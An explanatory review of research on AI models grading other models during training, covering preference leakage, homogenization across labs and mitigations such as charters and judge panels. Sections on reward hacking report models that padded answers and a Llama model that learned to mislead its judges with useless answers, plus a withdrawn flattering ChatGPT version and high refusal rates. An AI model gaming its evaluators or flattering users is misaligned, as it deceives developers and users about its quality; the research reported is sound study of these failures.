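GPT-4o's student wins 45.95% of comparisons on average, but GPT-4o as judge gives it a win rate 9.15 points higher, a relative increase of 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini also gives its own student 9.15 points more, a relative increase of 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two increases, 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the win rates the two judges give the same student, which here is 18.3 points.

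The table gives the scores for each pairing, averaged over the two benchmarks. The team added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a follow-up.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
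| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same style, the score would be zero. A high score also doesn't show which judge is responsible, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against the majority view of those three people, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

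The exact figures also depend on the judge's instructions. When the team reworded the Arena-Hard instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama stayed close to zero, so the broad pattern held.

### How closely related do the models have to be?

A developer might try to avoid the problem by using one model to write the training data and another to grade the result. Li and colleagues tested how different the two models need to be, with Mistral models as students and OpenAI and Google models as judges.

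| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance runs, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training data for a second Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the second model almost as much as the first. A developer who has never used GPT-4o could therefore get inflated grades from it by training on text from someone else's GPT-4o-trained model.

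GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same-series test, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the different-series test. The older pair may also have been less consistent, which would lower the score even if their preferences hadn't changed, so weak judging may partly explain the 2.8% figure.

When Li and colleagues mixed one model's answers with human writing or with answers from many models, leakage fell only in proportion to that model's share of the training data. They found no threshold below which it disappeared.

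Not every test finds leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to write 4,000 examples for an AI that coaches dental hygiene students, then trained two small models on up to 3,800 of them. None of their five judges met the team's criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But no dental expert has graded the answers, and the team notes that failing to detect a bias doesn't show that none exists.

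### Verdicts leak less than text

Only one experiment in *Preference Leakage* trained a model on a judge's verdicts. The team first fine-tuned Mistral on examples written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two answers to every prompt, and the team used DPO to train one copy of Mistral on each set of choices. The leakage score averaged 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval), compared with 23.6% for imitation.

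One would expect a lower figure from a judge, since it adds no words of its own, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one student and one pair of judges, and the significance tests covered only the imitation runs. The judges were also instructed to solve the problem themselves before labelling and to ignore length, which may have kept some of their preferences out of the labels. Online training might also have produced more leakage than DPO did.

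So circular grading probably inflates a model's score less when the rival supplied only verdicts, but 5.2% could still matter. If the models were evenly matched and both judges were equally biased, it could raise the win rate of a judge's own student from 50% to nearly 53%.

### Why judges favour students they can't recognise

Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers. The judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%, so preference leakage evidently doesn't depend on a judge recognizing its student's answers. But a small text classifier called BERT could tell the students' answers apart, identifying which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

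To find out what the judges were responding to, the team had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers before judging. Neutralising their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9%, and neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The same changes cut the score for Llama and Gemini less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The remaining score might come from deeper similarities, such as which points an answer covers, or from style that the rewriting missed.

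Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, which have definite answers, and higher on subjects such as writing and programming. It was also higher for verdicts justified by fairness than for those justified by completeness. A judge's grades are therefore least trustworthy on the questions where its values matter most.

Warning a judge about the problem didn't help. On a set of comparisons that people had labelled, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 without correction and 18.3 with an explicit warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The only large improvement, to 7.3, came from measuring the bias on separate, similar examples and subtracting it, which requires some human judgments.

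The effect on public leaderboards is harder to measure. Three versions of Vicuna, an open model related to OpenAI's GPT models, ranked 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on people's votes. This is consistent with leakage, but three versions of one model are weak evidence.

### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

A model trained for long enough may start to satisfy its judge without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Circular grading hides this too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

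Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. A developer who looked only at GPT-4o mini's grades would have kept training and released a worse model.

If Claude were simply a stricter grader, that could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not why one rises while the other falls. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the model's writing changed, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

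A stronger judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They measured how often GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected a rubric criterion that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o mini but stayed between 15% and 21% under gpt-oss-120b.

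These figures are probably underestimates. GPT-5.4 and both training judges came from OpenAI. A rejection counted only if all three graders agreed, so any mistake that GPT-5.4 shared with the training judge would not have been counted.

Changing the judge isn't enough to reveal the first judge's influence if the new one uses the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three graders to compare a model trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge to the original model. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the training rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

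About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The graders without rubrics were also language models, so their preference doesn't prove the original was better. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, and these graders chose the shorter ones, so their preference is harder to dismiss as that bias.

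### Top marks for useless answers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard for everything. The model scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

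The team then used reinforcement learning to train three small chat models under these judges, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results on 1,000 new prompts. Most of the chat models trained under judges that didn't reason eventually got top scores from their own judge, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b improved for a while and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

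The chat models trained under the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with both graders. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. From the scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to solve reward hacking.

The researchers then read 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that it had learned to mislead the judge. The answers didn't give users what they had asked for, but contained material that led the judge to award high marks. When the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to target this behaviour, gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it.

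The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The same Llama model scored 89.6%, although its answers were close to worthless to a user. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

A standard check of the judges would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 87.8, slightly better than the smaller of the two successful reasoning judges, at 85.9. Access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made the difference. When the team trained reasoning judges without it, the grades gpt-oss-120b gave the chat models collapsed again.

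One plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so a chat model that learned to fool the small judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark. The trick also worked when GPT-4.1 was the judge on a different benchmark. Both judges came from OpenAI, though, so a judge from another company might have caught it.

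### What an informative test needs

A test is informative only if its standard had no role in the training. An unrelated judge is the cheapest option. Yang and colleagues paid at least 20 times as much per token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o mini, but a developer can afford it for occasional checks. In their experiment, occasional checks were enough to reveal the decline.

A newer version of the training judge is only a partly independent evaluator. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trained a reward model on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet for the final evaluation. The leakage scores suggest that two models from the same family may still share some preferences. The paper also compared the reward model with human annotations of 100 examples and found 91% agreement, which is stronger evidence than Claude 4.5 Sonnet's evaluation.

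Even judges from different companies may have learned from much the same text. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) describes keeping the training and evaluation models strictly apart, but uses "leakage-free" to describe only the experiment, not the models' pretraining. Unrelated judges can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't guarantee they are right.

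When answers can be checked directly, as in maths, code and many factual questions, the judge's taste doesn't affect the score. But there is no answer key for how cautious or patriotic a chatbot should be. A developer can still measure things that require little judgment, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests or how long its answers are, and compare the results with those from before training. These measurements wouldn't show whether a change was an improvement, but they would reveal changes that an overall quality score could hide.

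For everything else, human ratings are the best available standard. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. If the frozen copy had also graded the final test, a good result would have meant very little. Instead, machine learning experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals.

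The evidence is weaker outside machine learning. For medical plans and recent preprints, Goel and colleagues used a panel of leading AI models as graders and measured relative improvements of 12% to 22%. The panel was independent of the training grader, but it scored the plans against the same kind of rubric used in training.

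## Does shared judging make different labs' models alike?

Qwen3-32B scored chat answers during the training of both Olmo 3 and Apertus, and GPT-4's verdicts in UltraFeedback have helped train many more models. If labs keep learning from the same few judges, their models may drift towards the same answers, which researchers call homogenization. Models from different labs already resemble one another in some striking ways, but the labs share much more than judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance the judges caused.

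### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together. The maximum similarity is 1, and answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

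Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a format. They instead measured the similarity between replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median was 0.70 to 0.72, near the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. A score of 0.71 may therefore reflect little more than two models answering the same request.

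Some of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, and the pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. But both answers in each original pair came from the same model, so they are weaker evidence of likeness between labs. A better human baseline would help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers.

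Parikh (2026) used a simpler test, without embeddings, in *The One-Word Census*. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, and to pick any word at all, usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When they could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Even the exceptions were alike, with mustard making up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

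In 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare the models with people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Oak was just as dominant as the favourite tree when models could reply freely, so the one-word format didn't cause this. This is good evidence that the models are alike, although a favourite tree is very different from a moral or political value.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

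Agreement between two models is not a concern when both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models got wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

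Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity measure that allows for accuracy:

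similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is the agreement above chance (0.097) divided by the most there could be (0.347), or 0.28. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more than expected from their accuracy alone.

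The team then asked nine judges to mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models were also more similar to the judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

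During training, a judge that shares a model's misunderstanding will reward answers that reflect it. If several labs use that judge, their models could all keep the same mistake. This is an inference from how judges mark answers, since Goel and colleagues didn't train models on those marks.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar errors. Mistakes in the answer keys may complicate this result. Two strong models that give the same "wrong" answer may both be right, and this would happen more often as models improve.

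### Are models becoming more alike?

How much more alike different labs' models have become depends on what researchers measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a falling distance between model families.

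Embeddings miss much of what makes two answers different, though. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one model per year from each of five families on 25 measures of content, wording, layout and style. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but models grew less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. They differed more in vocabulary, answer length and especially how they opened and closed their answers.

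Sentence-by-sentence comparison also showed the content moving apart by 9.6%, and this measure matched people's ratings of meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did. The models may be converging on broad topics but not on the specific things they say.

### What else could make models alike?

Shared judges are one of at least six explanations, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

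| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared judges | Models grow more alike during preference training or reinforcement learning, mostly when they have the same judge |
| Overlapping pretraining data | The likeness already exists in base models |
| Distillation | A model resembles one particular teacher, including its phrasing |
| Common data vendors | Labs that share a vendor also share oddities, even if neither trained on the other's model |
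| Public leaderboards | Models converge on whatever the leaderboard rewards and differ elsewhere |
| Convergence on correct answers | Models agree where there is a right answer, but not on mistakes or matters of taste |

There is strong evidence that pretraining makes different labs' models alike. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models from Meta, Ai2 and Alibaba to complete metaphors after a cheerful, chatbot-style opening. Meta's Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while the other two most often compared it to a thief (85% and 76%). All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, even though no judge had scored any of them.

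Fortier and colleagues then tried to change Llama's choice of metaphor by fine-tuning it on about a thousand examples, only one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model kept writing about rivers. That changed only when the training data included five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor.

Pretraining can't fully explain the favourite images, because the favourite sometimes changed between the base model and the finished chatbot. Word frequency alone doesn't explain them either. Parikh calculated that if models chose among the answers they gave in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would average 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%. Pretraining text also contains more and more chatbot output, so a judge's influence on one company's model could reach another company's base model even if the second company never used a judge.

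Distillation and common vendors should both have their effect during supervised fine-tuning, when models imitate example answers. In three sets of open models, Parikh found that this stage moved models furthest towards the common one-word answers. That fits either explanation, but it also fits Fortier and colleagues' account that fine-tuning brings out preferences the base model already has. The identical iPhone phrases look more like copying, and Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination from synthetic text as possible causes, though they tested neither.

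There is almost no public evidence about vendors. The nearest open equivalent is a shared reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists models from nine developers among its annotators, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. A model trained on its scores learns a blend of those models' preferences. Blending should weaken quirks found in only one of them but preserve those they share.

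The effects of leaderboards are hard to separate from those of judges, since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use AI judges. A lab that releases whichever version scores best is letting the leaderboard's judge select its model, even if the lab trained on human labels. Qiu and colleagues' results are consistent with some pressure of this kind, because models became more alike in their use of lists, the feature most closely related to people's ratings of form. But their answer lengths moved apart by 31.5%, which would be unexpected if every lab were training toward the same preference for long answers.

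Models agree on tests partly because they converge on correct answers, and this probably explains some of the trend over time too. It can't explain the oaks, and Kim et al. and Goel et al. both designed their measures to exclude it.

### Evidence for the judges' share

The best hint that judging matters comes from two sets of open models whose makers published the models from every training stage. Qiu and colleagues compared Tülu 3, built on Llama, with Olmo 3, which Ai2 pretrained itself. The embedding distance between them fell by about a third with DPO, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172. Reinforcement learning then reduced it only slightly, to 0.164. The two models also grew more alike on the sentence-level and word-overlap measures, unlike in the comparison across years.

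We would expect this pattern if shared judging made models alike, but Ai2 built both models. Their preference data came from similar recipes, both with an OpenAI judge and many answers written by other companies' models. Some of Olmo 3's preference pairs had no judge, and DPO on other models' answers also teaches a model to imitate them, so we can't attribute the fall to the judge's verdicts alone.

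Other measures show less change at this stage. Parikh found that later training barely affected one-word answers, and Fortier and colleagues found only a modest rise in how much a single model repeats itself. These results don't necessarily conflict with findings of larger changes. A one-word answer such as "oak" gives a judge little to evaluate, but a judge can affect which points a long answer covers.

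Judges could also narrow a model's answers by scoring equally good ones differently. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with those of reward models and AI judges. The automatic scores matched people's ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Some drop is inevitable, since there is less to match when answers hardly differ. Still, a scorer that ranks one of two equally good answers higher will train models to prefer that answer at every lab that uses the scorer.

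Using different scorers wouldn't always stop labs' models from becoming alike. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models from three developers, and all five preferred a flatly stated wrong answer to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". Three labs could each choose a different one of these reward models and still make their chatbots more confident.

### How a shared judge would act on two different models

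The odds formula suggests that a shared judge can at first make models less alike. Suppose one lab's model hedges in 10% of its answers and another's in 30%, and both labs train under the judge from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds of hedging by 7.4. After one round, the models hedge in 45% and 76% of their answers, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 31.

After a second round, with each lab measuring drift from its first-round model, the two models hedge in 86% and 96% of their answers. After a third, they hedge in 98% and 99%. The shared judge pushes both models toward more hedging, and they end up alike only because the rate can't exceed 100%. With a stronger drift penalty or fewer rounds, they would keep much of their original difference.

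Christian and colleagues found that training on identical preference data narrowed the gap between their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models but did not close it.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to isolate how much a shared judge contributes to the similarity between different labs' models, though several have tested part of the question. The five-judge test by Liu, Harrington and colleagues used only one starting model and didn't measure values. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* measured political opinions but didn't compare AI judges.

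A proper test would train identical copies of several base models with the same prompts and settings, and vary only the source of the verdicts. Each copy of Llama, Gemma or Qwen could learn from the verdicts of one of five judges: GPT, Claude, Gemini or either of two separate groups of people. That makes 15 combinations, or 45 training runs if each is run three times. The models being trained would have to write all the answers themselves, so that no judge's text entered the training data.

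The rubric would also have to stay fixed, because it can reflect other models' preferences. In *QUBRIC* (2026), for instance, the same Qwen model writes the rubrics and scores answers against them, but it bases the rubrics partly on answers from teacher models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

Researchers could then compare finished models that started from different bases:

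judge's contribution = average distance under different judges − average distance under the same judge

If models were 0.30 apart under different judges and 0.27 apart under the same one, sharing a judge would account for 0.03. But if GPT, Claude and Gemini have similar tastes, swapping one for another will change little, and this figure will understate how much AI judging makes models alike. The two groups of people would provide a check, because in that case models trained under different AI judges would be closer together than models trained on the two groups' labels.

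The researchers could avoid relying on another judge by measuring refusal rates, forced choices between values and one-word answers. A university lab could probably afford the experiment if it used models of around 8 billion parameters.

### Why would it matter?

The theory of algorithmic monoculture began with hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) considered firms that screen applicants with the same algorithm. These firms can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment, because they lose the benefit of independent second looks. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) were concerned with the applicants, since someone the algorithm misjudges may be rejected by every firm that uses it.

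Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The gap overstates the harm, because some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would also have agreed to reject many of them.

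A good kind of answer that a popular judge underrates is like a rejected applicant. If one lab's judge gives blunt advice low scores, users who want bluntness can go to a competitor, but not if every lab uses that judge. Users can partly remedy this through prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers became more varied when the prompt asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

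Shared blind spots are more serious when one company's model checks another's. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a calculation for safety techniques that applies equally to judges. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%.

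Today's models evidently share some of their mistakes but not all of them, so an outside judge is still worth having. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes training a model on its own solutions to maths problems, keeping only those that matched a chosen answer. The model's score rose by 4.5 points when that answer was the consensus of other models, by 1.5 when it was the model's own majority answer, and by 5.5 when it was the true answer.

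### Is some convergence a good thing?

Models from different labs shouldn't differ on whether to help someone make a nerve agent. If shared judges spread a reliable refusal to help, or a habit of admitting mistakes, they create a common standard, much like a building code. Even when models follow the same rule, it would be better if their labs' safeguards failed in different ways, so that a trick that works on one model is less likely to work on the others.

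The case is weaker on contested questions, where agreement is persuasive only if the parties reached it separately. If ten models give the same answer about euthanasia because the same judge graded them all in training, their agreement is no more persuasive than a single model's answer.

It also isn't clear that models are converging on what people want. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of texts, and found that newer models had developed a common taste that differed from the readers'. On a scale where 0 is chance, two models from 2024 agreed at 0.056 and two from 2026 at 0.178, while the human level was about 0.04. Selecting the models' sentences by the same procedure as the readers' halved the gap but didn't remove it.

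Different labs' models still differ in their values, as their answers on abortion in Timoneda's test showed. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares models' judgments about stories in several languages. After subtracting what the models had in common, it found that a model's judgments in one language still resembled its own judgments in another, with an average correlation of 0.56. Each model seems to have a way of judging that stays recognisable across languages.

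Judges differ too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that four AI judges varied in how much they favored content that only one of the answers contained, and that one from Skywork lacked the others' length bias. A lab's models can also become less like other labs' models. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly conventional one-word answers. Claude models did too, until the fifth generation reversed the trend. In all eight attempts, Claude Fable 5 named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit.

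## How can a developer borrow a judge and keep its own values?

A developer that stops using a rival's model as a judge usually turns to an in-house judge or paid human labellers. Their verdicts also reflect preferences, as any judge's do, so switching only changes whose preferences the developer trains on.

An in-house judge reflects the lab's own choices, and no competitor's terms restrict its use. But it is likely to share the trained model's misunderstandings, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights. A lab can also get its own training signals wrong. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases at OpenAI. Flawed personality training left some models talking about goblins far too often, and the company withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

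Human labels aren't neutral either. Findeis and colleagues analysed votes from Chatbot Arena and found that winning was more closely linked to formatting and length than to factual correctness. Checking a fact takes voters more work than noticing a bulleted list.

### What a rival can notice

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but it rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

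Each lab had designed its tests with its own models in mind, so the results don't rank the two companies fairly. The tests were useful because each lab looked for failures the other might have considered acceptable. A lab that sees refusing as the safe choice may not worry about a high refusal rate until a competitor points it out.

Neither company trained directly on the other's findings, so no preferences passed into either company's model weights. A developer can get much of the benefit of an outside opinion by using a rival's model only for checks. If it also wants to train on the rival's verdicts, it needs some way to limit the preferences its own model picks up from them.

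### Writing the values down

The most direct safeguard is to tell the judge which values to apply. *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss AI Initiative's technical report, describes doing this with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The team wrote a charter of 11 articles on subjects such as preventing harm, human agency and collective decision-making, drawing on Swiss traditions of neutrality and consensus. They gave Qwen the whole charter, a question and an answer, and instructed it to reply with a single number from 1 to 9.

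The team scored each answer by averaging all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one, instead of using the single score Qwen returned. If Qwen gave 7 a 40% chance and 8 a 60% chance, the answer scored 7.6. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

To check the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral replies, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow each article. That support is strong, but few people would object to "clear, accurate, and useful responses". Conflicts between articles are harder. Under the charter, the model should handle these trade-offs openly, but there is no rule for which article takes priority.

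The check on the judge was weaker. Qwen made good answers worse step by step, and the team tested whether its scores fell as the answers got worse. This can show that Qwen can detect a bad answer, but not that it would weigh neutrality against frankness as a Swiss reader would.

The training method also gave small preferences a lot of influence. It rewarded each answer by its rank among ten answers that the model had written to the same prompt:

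reward = share of the ten answers that score no higher

If all ten answers score between 7.0 and 7.1, the highest-scoring one still gets the full reward. When every answer satisfies the charter about equally well, the order may depend on Qwen's own preferences.

Written principles can change a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on a constitution written with public input with one trained on a standard constitution. The model trained with public input more often gave substantive answers to controversial questions that evidence could settle, but it declined more political questions. On harmful topics, it was more likely to try to prevent harm, while the standard model tended to disengage. Two of the researchers designed the prompts to bring out such differences, so the comparison doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice them.

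A rubric seems to override more of a judge's leanings when it is more specific. GPT-5 mini could reward a model for not refusing, and Gemini could reward political balance, because the instructions named the behaviour. A general rubric does much less. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026), a different paper from the five-judge training experiment of the same title, compared ways to reduce judge bias. It gave five judges a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judges' agreement with people changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

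*JudgeProfile* suggests this is because a rubric lists criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts. In one of its examples, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which plan was better. A rubric that asked for specific and insightful answers would not have resolved that disagreement.

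### Panels of judges

A developer can also dilute one company's preferences by combining judges from several companies. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 as judge with three smaller models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Command R from Cohere, where the researchers worked. The three models judged separately, and the researchers took a majority vote on right-or-wrong questions and averaged the scores on the rest.

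On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, and it cost seven to eight times less. On the first set, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this gap came from GPT-4's instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. On another set, the panel's errors varied less from one graded model to the next than any single judge's did, so it was less likely to favour particular models. The standard deviation was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

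Averaging judges also averages their biases. Suppose three judges give hedged answers bonuses of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The panel's bonus is 0.1, which would raise hedging from 10% of answers to 14% in the earlier worked example. The first judge alone would raise it to 45%. If all three judges favor hedging, with bonuses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.4 and hedging rises to 35%.

Real panels look more like the second case. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, that many people had already answered. They measured how closely the judges' votes matched the spread of human answers. A panel of 32 judges did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. The reason is that a panel's error has two parts:

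panel's error = error the judges share + individual error ÷ number of judges

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. The team estimates that 32 judges achieved 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges could.

Choosing a more varied panel of judges helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and made its majority vote slightly more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges had been making much the same mistakes. The test questions were about language rather than values, so the exact figures may not carry over to preference labels.

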